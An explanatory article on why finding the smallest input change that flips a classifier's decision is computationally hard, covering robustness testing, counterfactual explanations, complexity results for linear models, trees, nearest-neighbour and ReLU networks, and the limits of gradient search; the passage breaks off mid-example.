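# Why the smallest input change that flips a classifier is hard to find, and why greedy and gradient search fall short

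## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input might be a photograph, a film review or a row in a table of loan applicants, and the classes might be "cat" and "dog", or "approve" and "refuse". The smallest change that alters a trained classifier's decision on a particular input is the one that modifies the fewest parts of that input. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOCUSBRANCH* that altering a few well-chosen pixels can be enough to make a neural network misclassify an image. Finding the smallest such change, and knowing that it is the smallest, is much harder than finding some change that works.

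An input is made up of features, such as pixels, words or table entries. A typical classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision changes when the margin falls below zero, and the inputs where it is zero make up the decision boundary.

The set of features that a change alters is its support, and the number of features in the support is its L0 count. The count doesn't depend on how much each feature changes, so a pixel that goes from black to nearly black adds one, as does a pixel that goes from black to white. A minimum change is one that flips the decision with the lowest possible L0 count.

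The number of features a change alters depends on what counts as one feature. Deng and colleagues count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 features. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, let each colour value vary separately, so the same image has 3,072. For text, the natural unit is the word. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, show that the same mathematics covers an attacker who may replace up to a fixed number of words in a sentence.

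### Who wants the answer

Much of the demand for finding the smallest change comes from people who test whether classifiers are safe to rely on. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, and a classifier is fragile at an input if a very small alteration makes it misclassify that input. Testers measure this over a whole test set with robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack that may alter up to a given number of features, called the budget.

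Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that a single perturbation budget is a poor basis for comparing classifiers. As the budget grows, robust accuracy falls at different rates for different classifiers, and the curves can cross, so which one looks more robust can depend on the budget tested. They also note that available benchmarks leave out sparse changes, which alter few features, although a classifier that withstands faint noise across a whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

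The other demand for small changes comes from people affected by the decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the outcome to differ, and in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) the ideal one alters values as little as possible. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that rejects papers automatically, and an author who learns that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. In the loan example in *FCx* (2026), there are three feasible ways to get approval, and the most desirable is the one with the fewest modifications. *RecourseBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for generating such advice, treats changes to fewer features as simpler to understand and carry out. To judge the advice, it also measures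 how far the values move and whether the altered record resembles real ones.

The law partly supports telling people what change would have altered a decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a contract worth €10 a month. It says that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far different data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. In the United States, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the consumer finance regulator's official commentary on credit refusals, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is less demanding than requiring lenders to identify a minimum change, because they need not show that fixing the listed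 factors would have led to approval.

One search can serve both groups. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026), a model gives a person in an insurance dataset a 0.430 probability of buying a policy and so classifies them as unlikely to buy. The change that flips this decision is mainly to relationship status, with smaller changes to two insurance-related entries. An auditor learns something about what the model depends on from this result, but it is useless as advice to the customer.

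### Two forms of the problem

Write x for the original input and δ for the change, a list of amounts to add to each feature. The problem then comes in two forms:

- Fewest changes: minimise the L0 count of δ, provided that the margin at x + δ is below zero and every feature stays within its permitted range.
- Lowest margin: minimise the margin at x + δ, provided that the L0 count of δ is at most k and every feature stays within its permitted range.

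Robustness researchers usually measure the margin against the true class, which is also the predicted class when the input is correctly classified. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) sort attacks on classifiers into two families along these lines and describe a trade-off between them. Pushing the margin far below zero tends to require more changes, while an attack that tries to make few changes tends to end up only just across the boundary.

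An exact method for the second form also solves the first. One can compute the lowest margin with a budget of 1, then 2, then 3, and stop at the first budget where it is negative. That budget is the L0 count of a minimum change, because a lowest margin of zero or more means that no change within the budget flips the decision. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the lowest margin never rises as the budget grows. Binary search can therefore find the same budget, and with 784 features it needs at most ten runs. Barceló and colleagues study the yes/no version that complexity theorists prefer, in which one decides, for a given k, whether any input that differs from x in at most k features gets a different output.

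This procedure depends on the method finding the exact lowest margin at each budget. If the method returns 0.3 when the true lowest margin is −0.1, the procedure misses a change that flips the decision and moves on to a larger budget.

### A five-feature example

Here is a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has five features, a, b, c, d and e, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. The input of interest has all five at 0, and the margin is

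margin = 2.5 − a − 0.9b − 0.8c − 3 × max(0, d + e − 1)

Raising a, b or c lowers the margin steadily. The features d and e behave differently because the last term stays at zero until their sum passes 1, then lowers the margin by three for every further unit. Since raising a feature never raises the margin, the best change on any support sets every feature in it to 1, which leaves only the choice among the 31 supports.

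Changing any single feature fails to flip the decision. Changing a lowers the margin from 2.5 to 1.5, changing b lowers it to 1.6, and changing c lowers it to 1.7. Changing d or e alone leaves it at 2.5.

Of the ten pairs, {a, b} lowers the score to 0.6, {a, c} to 0.7 and {b, c} to 0.8. Adding d or e to a, b or c lowers the score no further than that feature does alone, so those six pairs get no lower than 1.5. The last pair, {d, e}, gives 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. It is the only pair that flips the decision, so it is the minimum change, with an L0 count of 2.

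Changing {a, b, c}, without d or e, also flips the decision, because the margin becomes 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2. Restoring only a raises the margin to 0.8, restoring only b raises it to 0.7, and restoring only c raises it to 0.6. The change is therefore irreducible, meaning that restoring any one altered feature undoes the flip. It is still one feature larger than necessary. Someone who checked it by restoring features one at a time would find nothing to remove and might wrongly conclude that three was the minimum.

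The second form of the problem has these solutions for the same classifier:

| Budget | Best support | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 1.5 |
| 2 | {d, e} | −0.5 |
| 3 | {a, d, e} | −1.5 |
| 4 | {a, b, d, e} | −2.4 |
| 5 | {a, b, c, d, e} | −3.2 |

The margin first turns negative at a budget of 2. The best pair is d and e, which does not include the best single feature, a. This happens because d and e are complements, meaning that their joint effect on the margin exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Each has no effect alone, but together they have an effect of 3.

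### What a successful search proves

Suppose a search on this classifier returns {a, b, c} as a change that flips the decision. The minimum is then at most 3, but the result doesn't show whether it is lower. The same is true of every search that works by finding examples. Scionis and colleagues state this as a general inequality: the change an attack returns is always at least as large as the true minimum. This error carries over to robust accuracy, so a high figure may be due to a strong classifier or a weak attack, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

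The error can be large. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attack, Cinà and colleagues found that an earlier method, Fast Minimum Norm (FMN), changed a median of 58 values to cause a mistake, while their own method, σ-zero, changed 23. Someone testing with only FMN would have thought the classifier more than twice as robust as it was. The true minimum could be lower still, because 23 is only an upper bound.

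Closing the gap from below requires a certified lower bound, which is a proof that no change with a given L0 count or less flips the decision. According to Deng and colleagues, it is enough to show that the margin stays above zero for every input within that budget, which exact solvers can do for some networks when the budget is small.

Trying every possible change to get such a proof would take too long. A 28 by 28 image, like the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, has 784 pixels. Deng and colleagues put the number of ways to choose five of them at about 2.4 trillion. A computer that tested a million sets a second would need four weeks for one image, even if it tried only one combination of pixel values per set. With ten pixels, there are about 2 × 10²² sets. The problem is also NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

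### Slopes, dents and dead ends

Most practical methods therefore follow the margin's gradient downhill. The gradient lists how fast the margin changes when each feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. At the starting point of the example, it is (−1, −0.9, −0.8, 0, 0). The two zeros belong to d and e, the features that make up the minimum change.

A search that moves in proportion to the slope barely moves where the slope is close to zero. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. At x = 4 its slope is about 0.0013, so a search that starts there stays stuck for a long time.

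In the example, the level stretch comes from the function max(0, x), or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum, and their scores, plotted against the inputs, form flat facets that meet at creases. The five-feature classifier is a small network of this kind. Since a, b and c are never negative, a ReLU would leave them unchanged, so four ReLUs and one weighted sum reproduce the margin exactly.

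A downhill search can also stop at a local minimum, where no nearby point is lower, and miss the global minimum, where no point anywhere is lower. This cannot happen when minimising a convex function over a convex set, because every local minimum is then a global one. *Unconstrained convex optimization* (Davenport and Romberg, 2026) defines a set as convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. The search for a minimum change lacks the guarantee that every local minimum is global, for reasons that involve two separate sets.

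The set of inputs that the budget permits is not convex. With a budget of 1, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) are both permitted, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), is not, because it differs from the original in two features. The budget is an either/or rule (alter this feature, or that one, or that one), and Davenport and Romberg warn that such rules generally produce non-convex sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the case of three features and a budget of 2, where the permitted inputs form three flat sheets that cross at the original input, with empty space between them.

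The other is the set of inputs on the far side of the decision boundary. If the margin were a plain weighted sum, the boundary would be straight and this set would be convex. A ReLU network's boundary can bend at each crease, so the set may not be convex. For example, in a square with the original input in the lower left corner, the boundary might run from the top edge to the right edge and bulge away from that corner. If one flipped input lies just beyond the boundary near the top and another just beyond it at the far right, the straight line between them passes through the bulge, where the old decision still holds. The same happens in the five-feature classifier. Changing either {a, b, c} or {d, e} flips the decision, but the midpoint between those two altered inputs has every feature at 0.5 and a margin of 1.15, so it keeps the old decision.

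With a budget of 2, the altered input (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a margin of 0.6 and is a local minimum. Any small step away from it leaves a and b altered, which uses the whole budget, and both are already at their best values. The global minimum is at (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), with a margin of −0.5. Any continuous path between the two that stays within the budget must pass through a point where either no feature differs from the original input or only d or e does. The margin at every such point is 2.5, the same as for the original input, so it must rise from 0.6 to 2.5 before it can reach −0.5.

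## What makes the problem hard in theory

A minimum change could be hard to find for three reasons. The inputs within a given L0 limit don't form a convex set, the decision boundary can bend, and features can interact, as d and e do in the five-feature example. Neural networks usually involve all three, so we can't tell from a network which one matters. Simpler classifiers involve only one or two, and theorists have worked out how hard the problem is for many of them.

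An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the classifiers below, the problem of deciding whether changing at most k features can flip a decision is in NP, because the altered input serves as the proof. A computer can check it by running the classifier on it and counting the features that differ from the original.

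A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers usually give a reduction, which is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the known one in polynomial time.

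### Features that act separately

The margin of a two-class linear classifier is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Barceló and colleagues, who call these classifiers perceptrons, prove that the minimum change is easy to find when every feature is either 0 or 1. To test whether k flips are enough, one computes how far flipping each feature alone would lower the margin, then checks whether flipping the k features with the largest effects changes the decision. If features can take a range of values, the same procedure works with the largest effect each feature can have within its range.

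Sorting works because the effects of changing each feature add up. Swapping an altered feature for an unaltered one with a larger effect lowers the margin, so no other set of k features lowers it more than the k with the largest effects. With more than two classes, one sorts once for each rival class and keeps the smallest change found.

Without its last term, the margin in the five-feature example would be 2.5 − a − 0.9b − 0.8c. Sorting the features by their separate effects gives a, b, c, with running totals of 1, 1.9 and 2.7. Only 2.7 exceeds 2.5, so flipping the classifier takes at least three changes. With the last term restored, sorting still gives {a, b, c}, but it misses a smaller set because d and e each have a separate effect of zero.

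Limiting how many input features can change produces a set of permitted inputs that is just as non-convex for a linear classifier as for a neural network. Since the problem is easy for a linear classifier, this limit alone can't be what makes it hard.

A bent boundary alone doesn't make the problem hard. A decision stump adds one number to the score if a single feature is below a threshold and another number if it is above. Some classifiers sum hundreds of stumps. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) group the stumps by feature, which makes the score a sum of step functions, one per feature. They find the step that lowers the score most for each feature, then sort the features by the size of that drop. With T stumps and n features, this takes time proportional to T + n log n.

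The inputs that flip such a classifier need not form a convex set. Suppose two features both start at 0, and the margin is 1 minus 2 for each feature that exceeds 0.8. Raising either feature to 1 flips the decision. At the midpoint between those two altered inputs, both features are 0.5 and the margin is still 1, so the decision does not flip. Sorting still works because each feature's step function is easy to search separately, however many steps it has.

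The problem can become hard for stumps when change is not measured by the number of features changed. The Lp norm of a change raises the size of each feature's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is the total change across features, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞, the limiting case, is the largest change to any one feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that for every finite p above zero, deciding whether a change within a given Lp norm can flip a sum of stumps is NP-complete.

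The proof is a reduction from Knapsack, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some selection of items, each with a weight and a value, weighs no more than C and is worth at least D. The reduction makes one feature and one stump for each item. Under L1, moving the feature to the stump's threshold takes a distance equal to the item's weight and lowers the score by the item's value. A limit of C on total movement corresponds to the knapsack's capacity.

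For example, suppose that one feature lowers the margin by 7, but only if it moves 6 units, and that two others each lower it by 5, but only if they move 5 units. Total movement is limited to 10 units. The first feature has the largest effect, both overall and per unit of movement. Choosing it leaves only 4 units, too few for either of the others, so the margin falls by 7. Choosing the other two lowers it by 10. If the margin starts at 9, only that pair flips the decision.

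Under L0, every changed feature counts as 1. A knapsack whose items all weigh the same is trivial, because taking the most valuable items is always best. With a limit of two changes, the best choice is the 7 and a 5. L∞ is also easy, because each feature can move up to the limit without reducing how far the others can move. So for stumps, L0 is one of the easy measures, even though the set of changes it allows is non-convex and the sets L1 and L2 allow are convex.

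### Features that act together

When features interact, sorting them by their separate effects fails, but another fast method may work. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with an interval for each feature. Moving an input into that box requires changing exactly those features whose values lie outside their intervals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore count these features for each leaf that gives a different decision and keep the smallest count. With m leaves and n features, the work is proportional to m × n.

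Suppose a decision tree tests whether d exceeds 0.5, then whether e does, and changes its decision only if both do. As in the five-feature example, changing either feature alone has no effect. Ranking features by their separate effects therefore doesn't help, but listing the tree's leaves immediately shows that the smallest change that flips the decision involves two features.

Listing every path can take too long in a free binary decision diagram, because branches that split can join up again, so a small diagram may contain an enormous number of paths. Barceló and colleagues instead work up from the leaves, computing for each node the smallest number of features that must change to reach a leaf with the other decision. Keeping the node's feature as it is gives the number of the child it leads to, and changing the feature gives one more than the number of the other child. The node's number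 is the smaller of the two. This works because "free" means that no path tests the same feature twice, so a change at one node can't affect a test further down.

The problem becomes hard once a classifier adds up the outputs of several trees. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that checking such ensembles is NP-complete when they contain multiple trees with at least two levels of questions. The result also holds for the L0 count. An input lands in one leaf of every tree, so ten trees with eight leaves each give up to 8¹⁰ combinations, or over a billion. A hundred such trees give up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best leaf can't be chosen in each tree separately, because a leaf in one tree may require a feature to be high while a leaf in another requires it to be low.

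The problem becomes easy again when an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree, a condition studied in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024). For L0 changes of any size, this means that no two trees share a feature. Features still interact within a tree, but the effects of different trees simply add up. An algorithm can then take the trees one at a time and record the best total effect for every budget from 0 to k. To add a tree, it tries each leaf and counts the features that must change to reach that leaf against the budget.

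Calzavara and colleagues also state that the L0 problem remains NP-hard for these ensembles, but their proof doesn't establish this. It starts from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a target, and turns each integer s into s separate features. A 12-digit integer would need at least 100 billion features, so just writing down the ensemble would take exponential time. Their own algorithm is evidence against NP-hardness, because it runs in polynomial time. Its work grows with the number of leaves times k, and k never needs to exceed the number of features.

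### One convex region can be hard enough

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the closest training example. Its boundary consists of many flat faces that meet at corners, and the inputs assigned a different class generally don't form a convex set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the minimum L2 change.

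For a 1-nearest-neighbor classifier, the smallest change can be found by solving one problem for each training example of another class. Each problem is to find the point nearest the original input that is closer to that example than to any example of the current class. Each condition "closer to this point than to that one" limits the search to one side of the flat surface midway between the two points. Together, the conditions define a convex polyhedron, a region with flat faces and no dents. Finding the point in this region nearest the original input, in straight-line distance, is a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The shortest distance across all these programs is the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier.

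Wang, Liu and colleagues show that, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, the smallest class-flipping change found on the straight lines from the input to training examples of other classes can be any number of times larger than the true minimum. Other researchers had claimed that the minimum must lie on one of those lines. The method that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose needs a lot of computation when K neighbours vote on the class, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with K.

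The smallest L2 change that reaches a non-convex region is easy to find if the region splits into a manageable number of convex pieces, but under L0 even a single convex piece can be hard. If every feature of the original input is 0, the smallest L0 change that reaches a polyhedron is the polyhedron's sparsest point, the one with the fewest nonzero coordinates, and finding that point is NP-hard.

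The standard source for this kind of result is a 1995 paper by Natarajan on systems of linear equations. NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, adapt its construction, which starts from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. Given m elements and a list of triples, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. Each triple gets a variable, and each element gets an equation requiring the variables for the triples that contain it to add up to 1. Each variable appears in three equations, so satisfying all m equations takes at least m/3 nonzero variables. Exactly m/3 is enough only if the triples with nonzero variables don't overlap, which makes them an exact cover. NGuyen and colleagues add that the minimization problem stays NP-hard if the variables can't be negative.

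Inequalities lead to the same difficulty through Set Cover, another NP-hard problem. Set Cover asks for the fewest sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element. Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {1, 2, 4, 5}. Give each set a variable, and require that for every element the variables of the sets containing it add up to at least 1:

- A + C ≥ 1, for elements 1 and 2
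- A ≥ 1, for element 3
- B + C ≥ 1, for elements 4 and 5
- B ≥ 1, for element 6

These inequalities define a convex polyhedron. At any point in it, the sets with nonzero variables cover every element, since otherwise some sum would be 0. Conversely, setting the variables of any cover to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a point in the polyhedron. The nonzero variables at the sparsest point therefore identify the smallest cover, which here is A and B.

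The same construction shows that the L0 problem is hard for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose one training example of the other class lies inside such a polyhedron, and its reflections across each face are examples of the current class. The inputs closest to the inside example are then exactly those in the polyhedron. So the L0 problem is NP-hard even with a single example of the other class, a case in which the L2 problem takes only one quadratic program.

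Flipping a finished linear classifier with the fewest changes only requires sorting the features by how much each can move the score, but closely related problems are much harder. In *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems*, Amaldi and Kann (1995) study how to solve a linear system with the fewest nonzero variables. They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor of that minimum, for any of the NP-hard versions they study. Under the same assumption, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can design linear classifiers that use close to the minimum number of features.

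| Classifier | Measure of change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | L0 | Polynomial, by sorting |
| Sum of stumps | L0 | Polynomial, by sorting |
| Sum of stumps | Lp, with p above 0 and finite | NP-complete |
| Single tree | L0 or any Lp | Polynomial, by listing leaves |
| Sum of trees | L0 or any Lp | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour | L2 | Polynomial, by one program per example |
| Nearest neighbour | L0 | NP-hard |

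Under the L0 count, every hard case in this table involves interaction between features. When the margin is a sum of separate effects, sorting always works, however curved the boundary. Interaction can create too many pieces to list, as with sums of trees, or it can tie features together within one piece. The slanted faces of a polyhedron tie features together because how far one feature must move depends on what the others do. A tree's boxes avoid this problem because whether a feature lies inside its interval doesn't depend on the other features.

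### Neural networks

Neural networks have both problems. Each ReLU is on when it receives a positive number and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is linear, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polyhedron with slanted faces. In the five-feature example, only the last ReLU switches, so there are two patterns. The smallest set of changes that flips the decision is {a, b, c} while d + e is at most 1, and {d, e} once d + e exceeds 1. Two patterns are easy to compare, but a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, although usually many of them can't occur.

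Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Their exact solver, Reluplex, could take a few hours to check one input to a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex measures change by L∞, so it doesn't answer the L0 question directly.

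Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the fewest feature changes that flip a classifier's output takes polynomial time for perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams, but is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks built from layers of ReLUs. They show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a few layers by reducing from Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes in a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen end.

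Weng and colleagues use Set Cover, and their network is small enough to follow by hand. Take the same three sets as before. The network has one input for each set, and changing an input from 0 to 1 means choosing that set. It has one hidden unit for each element, which gives 1 if at least one chosen set contains the element and 0 otherwise. Element 1 is in A and C, so its unit computes

1 − max(0, 1 − A − C)

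With both inputs at 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. With either or both at 1, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. The unit for element 3 depends only on A, and so on for the rest. The output then adds up the six hidden values and computes

max(0, sum − 5)

The output stays at 0 until the sum reaches 6, when it becomes 1. If the decision flips once the output passes 0.5, the margin is 0.5 minus the output.

| Inputs changed | Elements covered | Output | Margin |
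|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |

The minimum change is A and B, the smallest cover. The margin doesn't reflect progress toward this cover, because it is the same with five elements covered as with none. Greedy search has trouble here because the minimum leaves out C, the largest set.

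The construction takes polynomial time and turns any collection of sets into a ReLU network with one input for each set and one hidden unit for each element. A polynomial-time method for finding the smallest input change that flips any ReLU classifier would therefore solve Set Cover in polynomial time.

The reduction also works when inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. For the output to rise above zero, the six hidden values must total more than 5. None of them can exceed 1, so all six must be above zero, which means every element must belong to at least one altered set. The inputs that flip this network form a convex polyhedron, so linear programming, a fast method for problems with linear costs and constraints, would find the smallest L1 change. The difficulty in this network therefore comes from the L0 count. To prove hardness under L1, Weng and colleagues need a more complex network,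 in which an input has no useful effect until it is close to 1.

### How close a fast method can get

Even guaranteeing a change within a small factor of the minimum is hard. In the Set Cover network, the number of altered inputs equals the number of chosen sets, so an approximation guarantee for one problem carries over to the other. Earlier theorists had shown that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest cover, where n is the number of elements and o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Weng and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to minimum changes in networks with n hidden units. For 10,000 hidden units, ln n is about 9.2.

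This limit applies to certified lower bounds as well as attacks. If a fast method could always prove a lower bound of at least one ninth of the true minimum, multiplying that bound by nine would give an upper bound at most nine times too high. The theorem rules out this kind of guarantee for large networks.

The problem is harder for networks in general than the ln n bound implies. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLUs can reproduce any logical circuit. For inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore check whether its inputs satisfy a logical formula, and finding inputs that satisfy one is an NP-hard problem known as SAT.

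Suppose a network changes its decision in two cases: when 100 of its inputs satisfy a given formula, or when another 10,000 inputs all change from their starting values. If the starting values meet neither condition, the smallest change that flips the decision involves at most 100 inputs when the formula has a solution, and 10,000 when it has none. A method that always came within a factor of 99 of the minimum could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. Enlarging the group of 10,000 inputs rules out larger factors too, as long as its size remains a fixed power of the formula's size.

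### From NP-hard to hard in practice

People often pass from "this problem is NP-hard" to "no fast method will find the minimum in practice". That conclusion needs several further premises:

- P and NP are different.
- The classifiers and inputs that people care about include hard cases.
- The minimum change is too large to find by trying every possible support.
- Only the minimum will do, so that some other change that flips the decision isn't good enough.

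As of early December 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. If they were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm for minimum changes would exist, although it might be too slow to use. Most computer scientists think they differ, but other beliefs about hardness have recently turned out to be false. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two in October. One was that deciding whether three numbers in a list of n add to zero takes about n² steps, but the new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps, but the new algorithm takes about n^2.9995.

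The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was more directly relevant to this problem. It was the conjecture that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2^(cn) steps when there are n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs in late October that ETH is false, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a simpler proof.

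OpenAI's algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time. The exponent falls from a multiple of n to a multiple of n log log n / √(log n), which is a tiny reduction at realistic sizes. For a million variables, log log n and √(log n) are both between 4 and 5 with base-2 logarithms, so they almost cancel. The NP-hardness results for networks, trees and stumps still hold, because they assume only that P and NP are different. The ln n limit also still holds. But Weng and colleagues had also used ETH to argue that even some algorithms slower than polynomial time couldn't beat ln n, and that result no longer has a proof.

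There is a reason to trust the assumption that P ≠ NP more than the assumptions that were disproved. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The three-number problem has no comparable link to such a broad class, and only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it in difficulty. This makes P ≠ NP more plausible but doesn't prove it.

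The premise about real classifiers is much weaker. NP-hardness means that, if P and NP are different, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some network and some input. It doesn't establish how common these failures are. It also can't apply to a single network and input, because a program could quickly print the right answer for that one case. The weights in the Set Cover network come from a proof, and training might never produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case and call for work on what makes particular models hard in practice.

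Some theorems show when the problem is easier under other measures of change. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks. It then replaces the fixed limit on the change with a penalty that grows with the square of its size. If the network is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, a heavy enough penalty outweighs the network's own curvature and leaves a function with a single peak, which a gradient method reaches quickly. A heavy penalty keeps the changes small, so the guarantee covers only modest amounts of robustness.

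That argument doesn't carry over to the L0 count. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moves and then stays flat, so it has no curvature to smooth out the bumps. It also lets a feature move across its whole range, far beyond the neighbourhood where a smooth network looks simple. The theorem shows that the problem can be easy for trained networks under one measure, but leaves open whether it is easy under the L0 count. Better evidence comes from measuring the gap between the changes that attacks find and the lower bounds that solvers prove.

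If the minimum number of changed features is very small, NP-hardness may not matter much. With n features that are each 0 or 1, there are roughly n^k or fewer ways to change at most k of them, and checking each one takes a single run of the classifier, so the search is polynomial for any fixed k. For k = 2 and 784 pixels, there are about 307,000 pairs, which a computer can test in moments. For k = 5, the same search would take four weeks. Both searches are polynomial for fixed k, so that description isn't very useful for judging whether a search is practical.

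Parameterized complexity is the branch of the theory that deals with whether k has to appear in the exponent of n. Barceló and colleagues give Vertex Cover as an example where it doesn't. An algorithm solves it in a number of steps that is about 2^k times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the multiplier is 1,024 however large the graph is. They contrast it with Clique, the problem of finding k nodes that are all joined to one another, for which most theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

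Like Clique, Set Cover probably has no algorithm of the Vertex Cover kind, because it is complete for a class called W[2] and theorists expect that no W[2]-complete problem has one. The Set Cover network has only one hidden layer and an output unit, so finding a minimum change is hard in the same way even for shallow networks. Exhaustive search is possible when k is small, but there probably isn't a general method for networks that keeps k out of the exponent of the input size.

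Barceló and colleagues also find that network depth affects difficulty on this finer scale. They consider networks whose weights have few digits and place the minimum-change problem in a hierarchy of increasingly difficult classes. With 6 layers, the problem is no higher than the tenth level, and with 36 layers, it is at least as hard as any problem in the eleventh. If the levels are distinct, as theorists assume, the problem is harder in the worst case for deeper networks.

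The October results weaken some of the support for this part of the theory. According to Computational Complexity, ETH had implied that the exponent for Clique must grow in proportion to k, and that proof no longer holds. The refutation of ETH doesn't by itself show that Clique has an algorithm like the one for Vertex Cover.

Some uses don't need the smallest change. An attacker needs only a change that works, and a loan applicant may accept advice to change three things when two would have been enough. Finding some change that flips a decision can be very easy. Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that in two-layer networks with random weights, a single gradient step, short in L2 distance, is usually enough.

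This result has little bearing on the L0 count. With random weights, almost no gradient entries are exactly zero, so one gradient step on a 784-pixel image changes nearly every pixel. In the five-feature example, a long enough gradient step, clipped to the allowed range, raises a, b and c to 1. This flips the decision with three changes, but the minimum is two.

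## Why projected gradient descent stalls when the number of changes is capped

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to attack an image classifier when the limit on the change is a distance. Each iteration has two parts. The gradient step moves the altered input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, whether or not the limit permits it. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest input that the limit does permit. With η for the step size,

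new δ = projection of (δ − η × gradient of the margin)

Practical attacks usually raise a loss instead, a smooth score that goes up as the classifier gives the true class less probability. Each iteration still has the same two parts.

### Budgets where it works

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) points out that researchers have mostly studied L2 and L∞ limits, because the changes they allow form convex sets. An L1 limit, which caps the total change, also allows a convex set and is useful to compare with a cap on the number of changes.

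Take a linear classifier with four features, p, q, r and s, which all start at 0 and can rise to 1. Its margin is

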